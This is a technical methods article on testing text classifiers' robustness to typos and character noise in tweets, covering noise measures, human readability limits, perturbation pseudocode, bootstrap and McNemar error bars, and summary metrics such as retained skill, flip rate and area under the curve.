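Changing "train" to "trian" takes two edits under this definition, but some versions of edit distance count a swap as one. The passage from Ryu and colleagues has 148 characters and 19 typos, five of which are swaps, so its distance is 13% if a swap counts as one edit and 16% if it counts as two. Ryu and colleagues report an average "normalised character-level edit distance" of 51% at the same setting, which is much too high for one typo per word. They also found that the distance fell when their program removed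 the last of the punctuation, whereas a plain edit distance would have risen. They must have used a different formula, probably one based on the similarity of the two strings, so their distances are not comparable with those from a standard edit-distance program.

Edit distance also doesn't show where the edits fall. Five edits in one word and one edit in each of five words give the same distance, but the second changes more words.

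Another option is to count the tokens that change when the classifier's tokenizer processes the altered text. This is closer to what the classifier receives, but it depends on the classifier. Tang and colleagues found that typos in 40% of the words in film reviews made BERT's input 29.8% longer but made the input about 1% shorter for PIXEL, a model that processes text as an image. If the horizontal axis showed the change in tokens, the same altered tweets would appear at different strengths for the two models, and their curves would not be comparable. Length alone also misses cases where one token replaces another. The term "token" can also be confusing because it sometimes just means a word between spaces, as in the rates from Ryu and colleagues.

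For tweets, the share of words actually changed is the best main measure of error strength. It is easy to understand, is the same for every classifier, and counts changed words rather than keystrokes. Edit distance is a useful second measure because it shows whether the misspelled words contain one error or several. Token counts are more useful for explaining a loss of accuracy than for measuring error strength.

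### Where the scale should stop

The scale should stop before people can no longer recover a tweet's label. If a program replaces every letter of a tweet at random, nobody can tell whether the tweet was positive or negative, so the stored label is no longer a fair standard for judging a classifier.

No single percentage marks the point where people can no longer read the text. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) cites studies that disagree about whether people can read through swapped letters and mixed capitals, and concludes that testing at one level is inadequate. Readability also depends heavily on the kind of edit. In an experiment described in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), six people tried to recover sentences in which a program had replaced letters with similar-looking symbols. Even at the 80% level, they recovered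 at least 93% of the characters on average, whereas random letters at that level would leave almost nothing readable.

Even for one kind of edit, strength predicts legibility poorly. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, tried to predict whether altered words were legible from the number of replaced letters and how much each replacement differed from the original. The predictions agreed with the researchers' own judgement only 56.7% of the time. However, the words had no context. People reading a tweet can use the surrounding words to work out a damaged one, so they may cope with more noise in a tweet than in single words.

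The limit also depends on the task. A reader who can make out only "worst" and "ever" can probably still choose between positive and negative, but may not be able to pick one of twenty emoji. In irony detection, corrupting a single hashtag can be enough to reach the limit. The tester therefore has to find the limit for each combination of task and edit, or at least for the most important ones.

Many published tests don't check whether the original labels still fit the altered text. Tang and colleagues keep the labels when up to 40% of the words have typos. Ryu and colleagues keep them up to their maximum setting, though they acknowledge that no people checked the altered passages. Keeping the labels is reasonable for light typos but much less so at the strongest settings.

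### Finding the limit with readers

The most direct method is to have people label the altered tweets, choosing from the classifier's list of labels plus "can't tell". They should not see the originals. Moradi and Samwald showed participants both versions, which works for checking whether the meaning has changed but makes the altered text seem easier to read than it is. Someone who has just read "the train was not late" can easily read "teh trian wsa nto laet".

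Readers also need to label some clean tweets, because people disagree about those too. If they match the stored label on 85% of clean tweets and 83% of altered ones, the noise has lowered agreement by only about two points, and the other 15 points of disagreement were there before the tweets were altered.

A study of reasonable size could use 200 tweets at six levels, including zero, with three readers for each version. That makes 3,600 judgements. Eighteen readers can share them so that each person sees every tweet only once and can't remember it from an easier version. At 15 seconds per tweet, this takes each reader about 50 minutes.

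With 200 tweets per level and a true rate of 85%, the measured rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with seven for 100 tweets. Using the same 200 tweets at every level makes comparisons between levels more precise, since some tweets are hard at any strength. The tester should decide in advance how large a drop is acceptable. Five points is a sensible choice because a study of this size could not reliably detect a much smaller drop.

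Each tweet should have an odd number of readers when there are two labels, so that the vote can tie only if someone answers "can't tell". In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021), ten medically trained readers voted on whether altered texts kept their meaning. The vote was tied for 10% of the texts in one group and 5% in another.

Agreement among the readers is as informative as their accuracy. Seth and colleagues collected three judgements on each pair of altered words in their test set, with four possible answers. All three people agreed on 49.1% of the pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 43.6%. Together these make 92.7%, compared with the 62.5% expected if everyone had guessed at random. The comparison with chance is essential for tweets, where there are often fewer labels. With three labels, at least two of three guessing readers will agree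 78% of the time, so a majority proves little. A measure such as Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement between pairs of readers and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If pairs agree 80% of the time and chance would give 33%, kappa is 0.70.

Checking both agreement and accuracy helps to separate two problems. When readers disagree far more than they did on the clean tweet, the noise has probably destroyed the information, and the tester should lower the maximum strength. When they agree on a label other than the stored one, the edit has probably changed the meaning, as deleting "not" does. Lowering the maximum won't help then, so the tester has to relabel the tweet or protect the word from edits.

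Paid readers also need checking. Seth and colleagues mixed in items they had already labelled themselves and removed anyone who got fewer than 70% of them right. They excluded 686 people for failing their first check and kept 150.

To save effort, a tester can begin with a few widely spaced levels and then add more near the point where the readers start to fail. Seth and colleagues did something similar over three rounds, using each round's answers to choose harder comparisons for the next. The tweets at each level should still be a random sample, because if the tester also picks difficult tweets, the readers' success rate will no longer be representative of the whole test set.

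Plotting the readers' results on the same graph as the classifier's curve helps show why accuracy falls. If both lose ten points between two levels, the label has become harder for everyone to recover, but if only the classifier's score drops, the weakness is in the classifier. Without readers, the cautious choice is to end the scale early and treat any stronger levels as a stress test whose labels are in doubt.

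### Placing the levels

Most of the levels should be at the low end of the scale, because accuracy often falls fastest there. Moradi and Samwald found that BERT lost 17.4 points on film reviews, averaged over their character edits, when each review had at most one edit, and 21.3 points when the maximum was four. More than 80% of the loss at the four-edit level was therefore already present at the one-edit level, and a test that began at four edits would not have shown this early drop.

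Many scales have little or nothing in this region. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports tests with one typo in every four, three or two words, so its mildest level misspells 25% of the words. The even steps in *Beyond Semantics* correspond to errors in 23, 41, 56, 67 and 76% of five-letter words, although they look finer.

Tang and colleagues doubled the strength at each step, which is a simple way to improve on even steps. Zhang and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same distance, for a related reason. They measured how easily models learn to detect perturbations, and found that the differences between perturbations were largest when few of the training texts had been altered. Although this is a different quantity from accuracy on altered tweets, even steps would also have hidden most of its variation.

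A reasonable starting scale for tweets is 0, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 40% of words actually changed. For five-letter words, the last five levels correspond to edits in about 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 10% of characters. A paper's "10% noise" may therefore sound mild, but if it counts characters, it matches the strongest level on this scale. If the readers begin to fail before 40%, the tester should lower the top level. If accuracy drops sharply between two neighbouring levels, adding a level between them is better than extending the scale. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so accuracy on unaltered tweets needs a separate mark at the left of the graph.

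## Running the test and putting error bars on it

Once the errors and strengths are settled, the test has six steps:

1. Freeze the trained classifier, including its tokenizer, its text cleaning and any threshold it uses to choose a label.
2. Fix the test tweets and their labels. These must be tweets that played no part in training or in choosing the model.
3. Make several perturbed copies of every tweet at each strength. Five is a reasonable number to start with.
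4. Run the classifier on the clean tweets and on all the copies.
5. Score the predictions against the stored labels, and average over the copies at each strength.
6. Plot the score against the share of words that actually changed.

In pseudocode, where a "unit" is a character or a word:

```
levels = 0, 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%
for each tweet t:
    for each copy k = 1 to 5:
        seed the random generator with (t, k)
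        for each unit i that may change:
            u[i] = random number between 0 and 1
            e[i] = random edit for unit i
        for each level p:
            text = t with edit e[i] wherever u[i] < p
            prediction[t, k, p] = classifier(text)
for each level p:
    score[p] = average over k of the score on all tweets
```

With 2,000 tweets, this makes 50,000 altered texts, not counting level zero. The tester should save every prediction, because the error bars depend on which predictions changed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar format for large language models, a grid that records whether the model answered each question correctly under each perturbation.

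The seed combines the tweet's number with the copy's number. If every tweet had the same seed, the errors would tend to fall in the same positions in every tweet, and a lucky or unlucky set of positions would not average out over the test set. Tran's program does this by default.

Level zero goes through the same code as the other levels to check that the program returns every tweet unchanged. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) describes an experiment without this check, which measured how often a language model answered questions correctly after a program had falsified some of the passages given to the model. A mistake in a formula made the program falsify one passage even at the "zero" level. The model answered 115 of 147 questions correctly with clean passages and 102 at "zero". Fourteen answers changed from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right, whereas chance variation would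 have produced changes in both directions. In a new experiment with a true zero level, the figures were 115 and 114. TextAttack's minimum of one edit per text could cause the same fault in a test on tweets.

A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time, but a large language model may not. Fasolino's model gave word-for-word identical answers to identical prompts only 88.4% of the time. A tester using such a model should run the clean tweets twice and report how many labels change. Kaplan (2026) calls this kind of comparison a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Without it, the flip rate may include label changes that the typos didn't cause.

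### Nested perturbation

The pseudocode draws the random numbers once per copy and reuses them at every strength, editing a unit when its number is below the strength *p*. Suppose the units are characters, and the letters of "train" get the numbers 0.62, 0.03, 0.41, 0.08 and 0.77. The program has chosen "e" to replace "r" and "o" to replace "i". The word stays "train" at 2%, becomes "teain" at 5%, and becomes "teaon" at 10%. Each stronger copy contains all the edits in the weaker ones. The amount of noise is still right on average, because a random number between 0 and 1 has probability *p* of falling below *p*.

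With separate draws, the 5% copy of a tweet might misspell its most important word while the 10% copy spares it. Accuracy can then rise from one level to the next by luck. Nesting reduces this effect, as the variance of the difference between two accuracies shows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_p - A_q) = \mathrm{Var}(A_p) + \mathrm{Var}(A_q) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_p, A_q)$$

Suppose random variation in the edits gives each accuracy a standard deviation of 0.45 points. If the edits are drawn separately for each error level, the difference in accuracy between two levels has a standard deviation of 0.64 points. If nesting the edits gives the two accuracies a correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation falls to 0.28 points.

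Nesting makes the curve smoother but no more accurate at any single strength. A draw that happens to hit important words at 5% still hits them at 10% and 20%, so the whole curve may be too low. A smooth curve from one nested draw doesn't show that the estimates are precise, so the tester still needs several independent copies. Even a nested curve can rise in places, because an extra typo sometimes turns a wrong prediction into a right one.

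The random numbers must belong to positions in the original tweet. Otherwise, deleting one letter would shift all the later ones and give them different numbers. Swaps also need a rule for when two of them involve the same letter. The program can make swaps in order of their random numbers, smallest first, and skip any that involve a letter it has already moved. If the error strength is set as a share of words, each word gets one random number and one typo chosen in advance.

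### Three sources of variation

A second tester who repeats the experiment will get a slightly different curve, for up to three reasons:

| What differs | How to estimate its effect | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The tweets in the test set | Resample the tweets | Use more tweets |
| The random edits | Compare copies of the same tweet | Use more copies or more tweets |
| The training run | Train the model again with other seeds | Average over more runs |

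Variation between training runs matters only for some questions. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes questions about one finished classifier from questions about the method that produced it. A company that will use one particular classifier can ignore other training runs, but a researcher who wants to show that one type of model is more robust than another needs to account for them.

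**Random edits.** To estimate their effect, take two copies of each tweet at the same strength and find the share *d* of tweets for which the classifier is right on one copy and wrong on the other. If it labels a random copy of some tweet correctly with probability *q*, two copies differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is twice the variance of a single result. For *n* tweets with *K* copies each, the edits therefore contribute a standard error of

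$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2nK}}$$

If *d* is 8% and there are 2,000 tweets, this is 0.45 points for one copy and 0.2 points for five.

One random draw of errors can therefore be enough to measure a large drop on a large test set. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) used a single seed for most of their measurements, at 13 noise levels with at least 1,000 texts each. Changing the seed moved the overall result by less than 0.3%. For a more sensitive comparison of models before and after training, they used ten seeds per level. Their main measures were graded scores, which probably vary less between draws than right-or-wrong labels do.

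Making ten corrupted copies of each of 2,000 tweets produces 20,000 predictions, but the sample still contains only 2,000 tweets. If unusually many of them are sarcastic, every copy of those tweets will be hard to classify. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent observations, and the same applies to copies of one tweet.

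The bootstrap avoids this mistake by resampling whole tweets. The tester draws 2,000 tweets from the test set at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the copies of each tweet together, then recalculates the curve. The tester repeats this at least 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results at each strength as the interval. This also works for macro-F1, which is not a simple average over tweets. Kaplan likewise resamples whole questions, each with six paraphrases, rather than individual paraphrases.

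Sometimes a single tweet is too small a unit to resample. Retweets and copied slogans can put nearly the same text into a test set many times, and those copies should be resampled together. Fasolino's 49 questions included only 37 different texts, so the intervals are computed by resampling those 37. In Miller's example of a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

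To measure how much the accuracy drop varies between training runs, the tester can fine-tune the model five times with different seeds and test each version on the same perturbed tweets. Suppose accuracy drops by 2.2, 2.7, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.9 points. The standard deviation is 0.65 points, so two single runs of the same method would often differ by about 0.9 points. If two methods are compared with one run each, a difference of that size could come from the seeds alone.

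Repeating only the fine-tuning does not capture variation from the earlier training on unlabelled text. To measure that variation, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT 25 times from different random starting points in *The MultiBERTs* (2021). Their "Multi-Bootstrap" resamples the training runs and the test examples separately, so the interval includes variation from both.

Some papers report only the spread between seeds, such as *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021), which gives means and standard deviations over five seeds. That is more informative than a single run, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that repeated runs on the same questions cannot show how much the result depends on those questions.

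### Comparing the same tweets before and after

Suppose a classifier labels 2,000 clean tweets and one perturbed copy of each, with these results:

| | Right on perturbed copy | Wrong on perturbed copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean tweet | 1,480 | 120 | 1,600 |
| Wrong on clean tweet | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 1,540 | 460 | 2,000 |

Accuracy falls three points, from 80% to 77%, but 180 tweets, or 9%, change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The gap can be even larger. Tran mentions that swapping easily confused words hardly changed the accuracy of any model tested, though it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

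Let *b* be the number of tweets that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. The drop is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{178.2}}{2000} \approx 0.67 \text{ points}$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 3 ± 1.3 points, or 1.7 to 4.3. The interval is paired because it compares each tweet with its own altered copy.

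McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether there is any drop at all. If the errors had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the 180 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{60}{\sqrt{180}} \approx 4.5$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Some software reports the square of the test value, which is 20 here, so a paper should state which form it uses.

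Now suppose the tester treats the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of tweets. The standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{2000}+\frac{0.77\times0.23}{2000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

The interval is then 3 ± 2.5 points, almost twice as wide as the paired interval. The tester would need about 7,600 tweets to get back to ± 1.3 with this method. They could no longer distinguish a two-point drop from zero, though they clearly could with the paired interval. Dietterich explains that this test is faulty because two accuracies from the same test set are not independent.

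Separate error bars on a robustness curve can mislead readers. In this example, the two accuracies have intervals of about ±1.8 points each, which overlap even though the drop is clear. It is better to give the paired interval for the drop at each strength, either on a second graph or in a table.

Testing more copies of each tweet narrows the paired interval. If the classifier gets one of two copies right and the other wrong 8% of the time, as in the earlier example, ten copies reduce the margin from 1.3 to 1.0 points. Even an unlimited number would leave it at about 0.97, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tweets. Treating all 20,000 predictions as independent would give a margin of 0.4 points, which is far too small. McNemar's test does not apply directly to several copies, but the tester can average each tweet's drop over its copies and divide the standard deviation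 of those averages by √*n* to get the standard error.

The size of the test set matters more. With one copy and the same rates of change, TweetEval's 784 irony tweets would give a margin of 2.1 points, while its 50,000 emoji tweets would give 0.3.

At the lowest strengths, few predictions may change, and the result can then depend on the version of McNemar's test. Suppose 12 tweets go from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The formula above gives a *p*-value of 0.046, while the exact version gives 0.077. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact version is too cautious and often misses real differences. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.049 here. With 180 changes, all the versions give the same conclusion.

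To compare two classifiers, the tester should run both on the same perturbed copies, subtract one classifier's drop from the other's for each tweet, and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. Checking whether each drop is significant doesn't show whether the drops differ. If one classifier loses 1.2 ± 1.3 points and the other loses 1.5 ± 1.3, only the second drop is significant, but the two are nearly the same size.

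### Common faults and how to spot them

Adding noise to the whole data set before splitting it into training and test tweets lets the classifier learn from the same kind of errors it will face in the test. *Noisy Text Data*, the 2020 study of BERT, perturbed training and test data together, so its curve shows how well a model can learn from noisy text, not how a model trained on ordinary tweets copes with new errors. Zhang and colleagues measure robustness with a model trained on unaltered text and treat training on perturbed examples as a separate experiment.

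The problem is worse if the program makes several copies of each tweet before the split. With five copies and a random 80/20 split, almost every test copy has another copy of the same tweet in the training data. The usual signs are accuracy that hardly falls as the error rate rises and scores well above other published results on the same data.

Accuracy alone can mislead when the classes are unbalanced. If 85% of the tweets are harmless, a classifier that calls every tweet harmless is 85% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 46% because its F1 score for the other class is zero. A classifier that starts doing this as errors increase may lose a little accuracy and then level off at 85%, which looks like robustness. When an accuracy curve flattens at the share of the largest class, the classifier may be assigning every tweet to that class.

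In the extreme case, a test set has only one class. Every test example in *NoisyHate* (2023) is toxic, so a classifier that labeled everything toxic would score 100%. The score depends heavily on the confidence threshold for labeling a text toxic, so the paper plots accuracy at many thresholds. Such a test also needs harmless texts, to show whether the classifier has become more likely to label any text toxic.

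Class balance also affects the bootstrap. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) let the class shares vary between bootstrap samples in a test of BERT on film reviews, and notes that this added variance. Letting them vary is right if the shares will also vary in new tweets. If the shares are fixed by design, the tester should resample within each class.

When a test uses a single seed and draws errors separately at each strength, the accuracy curve can rise and fall for no clear reason. With nested draws, the curve may show no sign of a problem, so the only check is to rerun the test with another seed. A comparison of 41 models, described in a later section, used one seed, so small differences in its ranking may be due to luck.

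Choosing noise levels after seeing the results can bias the report. A tester who tries many levels and reports only those with a dramatic drop in accuracy will exaggerate the effect, and one who stops just before the drop will hide it. Oddly spaced levels, such as 3, 7 and 12%, may be a sign of this. Adding a level where the curve falls sharply is still useful, but the tester should choose it using separate tweets or report every level tried. Kaplan faced a similar problem after a preliminary run on seven traits of language models. Kaplan chose the two traits with the clearest changes, wrote new questions for both, and reported only the results from those questions.

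**Ignoring scores below chance.** The chance level is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the text. Guessing at random among three labels gives about 33%, so a lower score needs an explanation. Often the classifier is giving most tweets the same label. If a fifth of the tweets are negative and the classifier calls every badly misspelled tweet "negative", accuracy falls towards 20%. If the classes were equal in size, accuracy would fall only to about 33%, but macro-F1 would fall to about 17%, half of what random guessing gives. Counting how often the classifier predicts each label at each error strength will show whether this is happening.

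If the predictions are still spread across the labels, the tester should check whether the edits changed the tweets' meaning, or whether the program used the classifier to choose the edits. The second fault explains the below-chance score in Sun and colleagues' "random" condition.

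## Reducing a curve to a number

Anyone who has to choose between classifiers or rank them will want one number for each robustness curve. Several reasonable ways of calculating that number can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. As an example, two invented classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same tweets, half positive and half negative. Strength is the share of words actually changed.

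| Strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy of B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

A starts six points ahead, the curves cross at 0.10, and B finishes ten points ahead.

Curves from real classifiers also cross. Tao and colleagues trained a small language model to judge film reviews, once on clean text and once with random character errors in some of the training texts. The version trained on clean text was more accurate on clean reviews (90% to 87%) and with 20% of characters replaced (71% to 68%), but less accurate with 30% replaced (57% to 62%). Replacing 30% of characters damages about 83% of five-letter words, so the noise-trained version led only at a noise level where the reviews' labels are in doubt.

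### Drops and ratios

The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under perturbation, or the number of extra mistakes per hundred tweets that the noise causes. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that most papers measure robustness by this kind of difference. Zhang and colleagues subtract clean accuracy from perturbed accuracy, so their robustness scores are usually negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

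At an error strength of 0.10, A's accuracy has dropped 12 points and B's has dropped 6. At 0.30, the drops are 34 and 18 points. The drop doesn't count the mistakes a classifier was already making before errors were added to the tweets. At 0.10, both classifiers make 22 mistakes per hundred tweets, even though A's drop is twice as large as B's.

Retained accuracy, or accuracy under perturbation divided by clean accuracy, is more convenient for comparing tasks with different clean scores. At 0.10 it is 0.87 for A and 0.93 for B. Tang and colleagues report the same information as the percentage of clean accuracy lost. However, the ratio includes accuracy that could be achieved by guessing. A's retained accuracy at 0.30 is 0.62, even though its accuracy is only six points above the 50% expected from guessing.

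Retained skill removes that credit by subtracting the chance level, *g*, from both accuracies. If *a*(ε) is the accuracy at strength ε, retained skill is

$$\frac{a(\varepsilon)-g}{a(0)-g}$$

Retained skill measures how much of what the classifier learned from the text still works. With two equally common labels, *g* is 0.5. At 0.10, A keeps 0.28/0.40 = 0.70 of its skill and B keeps 0.28/0.34 = 0.82, though their accuracy is equal. At 0.30, A keeps 0.15 and B keeps 0.47.

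The correction matters most when one label is common. In the earlier example with 85% harmless tweets, a classifier that falls from 93% to 89% accuracy retains 96% of its accuracy but only half its skill. With macro-F1, *g* has to be the macro-F1 of a classifier that ignores the text, which usually differs from the value of *g* used for accuracy.

Both ratios can mislead when a classifier was already inaccurate before any errors were added. These results from Tang and colleagues are for film reviews with typos in 40% of the words. PIXEL-tiny is a small version of the model that reads text as an image. The last column assumes a chance level of 50%.

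| Model | Clean accuracy | With typos | Drop in points | Retained accuracy | Retained skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3% | 73.5% | 19 | 80% | 56% |
| RoBERTa | 93.9% | 86.1% | 8 | 92% | 82% |
| PIXEL-base | 85.5% | 82.6% | 3 | 97% | 92% |
| PIXEL-tiny | 62.7% | 60.9% | 2 | 97% | 86% |

PIXEL-tiny has the smallest drop and does better than RoBERTa on all three measures of loss, but RoBERTa is 25 points more accurate on the damaged text. Tang and colleagues warn against treating a small change in accuracy as useful robustness when the model's accuracy is already near its minimum.

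Retained skill is also unstable when the clean score is near the floor. On a sentence-pair task with three possible labels, PIXEL-tiny scored 36.4% on clean text and 36.0% with typos, for a retained skill of 87%. If the clean score had been one point lower, retained skill would have been 129%.

Final accuracy and loss of accuracy gave conflicting results when Hendrycks and Dietterich ranked image classifiers. For each corruption, they added up a network's errors over five severities and divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network. Averaged over 15 corruptions, this ratio was 77% for the newer ResNet-50. But when they first subtracted the errors each network made on clean images, the improvement disappeared, and there may even have been a slight decline. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted images because it was more accurate in general.

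With A as the baseline, B makes 89% as many errors over the four noisy strengths, but only 51% as many extra errors. Dividing by a baseline is also useful when a tweet test combines several kinds of text error, because otherwise the most damaging kind, such as random word replacement, can dominate the average.

### Flip rate

The flip rate, the share of tweets whose predicted label changes, can't be calculated from the accuracies. A falls from 90 correct labels per 100 tweets to 78 at strength 0.10, so at least 12 labels must have changed. But A could also have mislabeled 22 tweets it had labeled correctly and corrected all 10 of its mistakes, for 32 changes. For B, the range is 6 to 38 changes.

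Suppose the saved predictions contain these changes per hundred tweets:

| At strength 0.10 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 14 | 13 |
| Wrong to right | 2 | 7 |
| Absolute drop | 12 | 6 |
| Flip rate | 16% | 20% |
| Share of right answers lost | 15.6% | 15.5% |

B loses half as much accuracy as A, but its predicted labels change more often. That matters to someone who wants near-identical tweets to get the same label, for instance when people copy a slogan and some mistype it.

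The last row divides the first row by the number of right answers on clean tweets. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports a version of this measure as "attack success rate", alongside the F1 score on perturbed text. Random typos aren't attacks, so "share of right answers lost" is a clearer name for them. The measure leaves out wrong answers that the noise corrects, so it can be high even when accuracy hardly changes.

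*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes two related measures that Anastasopoulos proposed for machine translation in 2019. The "robustness percentage" is the share of outputs that stay the same, or 100% minus the flip rate. It treats a changed output the same whether the input had one typo or ten, so the second measure divides the change in the output by the change in the input. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent is the flip rate divided by the realised edit rate. A's flip rate of 16% at an edit rate of 0.10 works out to 1.6 changed labels per hundred tweets for each 1% of words changed.

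### The area under the curve

All the measures so far use one strength at a time. To include the whole curve, a tester can calculate the area under it and divide by the width of the range, which gives the mean accuracy over that range. The usual method joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the resulting trapezoids. For strengths $\varepsilon_0 = 0$ up to $\varepsilon_N = M$, the mean is

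$$\bar a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a(\varepsilon_{i-1})+a(\varepsilon_i)}{2}\,(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_{i-1})$$

The result depends on where the range stops:

| Range of strengths | Mean accuracy of A | Mean accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0 to 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A tester could make either classifier win by choosing the range, which is another reason to take the upper limit from the readers and fix it in advance.

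If the tester takes a plain average of the measured points instead, their spacing affects the result. The five accuracies average 0.75 for A and 0.76 for B, a narrower gap than the trapezoids give, because three of the five noise levels are at or below 0.10. *Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* (2022) avoids this problem by using equally spaced noise levels. Trapezoids work with any spacing, so they suit a scale with most of its levels at the low end.

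Using a logarithmic axis is a deliberate way to give low strengths more weight. Zhang and colleagues used one to calculate the areas under their learnability curves. Between strengths of 0.05 and 0.30, B's lead over A is 4.1 points on an ordinary axis and 2.4 on a logarithmic one. A logarithmic axis can't include the clean score, because its strength is zero, and in this example that removes A's best result.

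On a linear axis of noise strength, mean accuracy is the accuracy to expect if every strength in the range is equally likely. Few real collections of tweets have such evenly spread noise, so the tester could instead weight the curve by measured noise levels.

Some measures subtract a baseline from the area. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) uses the area between a classifier's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier. If the curve falls in a roughly straight line, this area is half the clean accuracy above chance multiplied by the strength at which the classifier reaches chance. The same area can therefore come from high clean accuracy or from a slow decline. If chance is 50%, a curve that starts at 90% and reaches chance at strength 0.30 has an area of 0.06, and so does one that starts at 80% and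 reaches chance at 0.40.

Subtracting the same chance level from both classifiers' curves over a fixed range doesn't change which one ranks higher. Subtracting chance is more useful when tasks have different numbers of labels. *Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* instead subtracts another model's curve, so its score is the average advantage over that model.

### The strength at which a set loss is reached

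Sometimes a tester needs to know how much noise makes a classifier unusable. The tester picks an accuracy limit and finds the noise strength at which the curve reaches it, drawing straight lines between measured points.

| Limit | A reaches it at | B reaches it at |
|---|---|---|
| Ten points lost | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Half the skill lost | 0.167 | 0.283 |
| Accuracy down to 0.80 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Accuracy down to 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.150 |

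B withstands more noise than A under three of the four limits. But A is better if the classifier must stay above 80% accuracy, because B is only four points above that without noise. A loss relative to the clean score is a sensible limit for studying how classifiers degrade, but a fixed accuracy is better for choosing which one to use.

These strengths can be imprecise when the curve is shallow. B loses 0.6 points for each extra 1% of words changed, so an error of 1.8 points in its measured accuracy moves the crossing by three percentage points of strength. A's crossing is on the steeper part of its curve, so the same error moves it by only 1.5 percentage points. The tester can estimate this uncertainty by finding the crossing again in every bootstrap sample.

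McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, combine the crossing point with the area. They count the area under the curve only while accuracy stays above a "viability threshold", since a classifier below it would not be used at all. The threshold should come from the costs of mistakes in the application. If those are unknown, they suggest the following default for *C* classes:

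$$\tau = \frac{1}{C}+0.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)}$$

This gives 75% for two classes and 57% for three. It assumes equally common classes, so it is too low for hate-speech data in which 85% of tweets are harmless.

When the crossing points are interpolated, A has the larger viable area at a threshold of 0.80 (0.071 against 0.055), but B has the larger area at 0.75 (0.119 against 0.103). McCoppin and colleagues' approximate formula instead sets accuracy to zero at any measured strength below the threshold and then applies the trapezoid rule. With strengths spaced this coarsely, it gives 0.123 for A and 0.120 for B at the 0.75 threshold, which puts A ahead. They recommend spacing the strengths closely enough to give a smooth curve, but anyone testing only five or six levels should interpolate the crossing point.

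The threshold can also change which training method looks best. McCoppin and colleagues compared image classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations of different sizes. Training against large perturbations raised accuracy under strong attacks but lowered it under weak ones. With a 70% accuracy threshold, this counted as a net loss because the gains came at accuracies too low to be useful.

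### The Brier score

Accuracy registers a change only when the label flips. If typos reduce the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.55, a two-class classifier still gets the tweet right, although it is now close to guessing. The Brier score measures the error in the probabilities themselves. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, average the following quantity over all the examples:

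$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y_k)^2$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class *k*, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A score of 0 is perfect, and a classifier that always gives a wrong class a probability of 1 scores 1. Some versions omit the factor of one half, so their scores are twice as large.

With two classes, a tweet's Brier score is the square of the probability given to the wrong label. In the example above, it rises from 0.0025 to about 0.20. If the probability of the correct label falls a little further, to 0.45, the score rises to about 0.30 and the label flips. The Brier score therefore changes gradually, while accuracy changes only when a label flips. A classifier that always gives each label a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, so a useful one should score lower.

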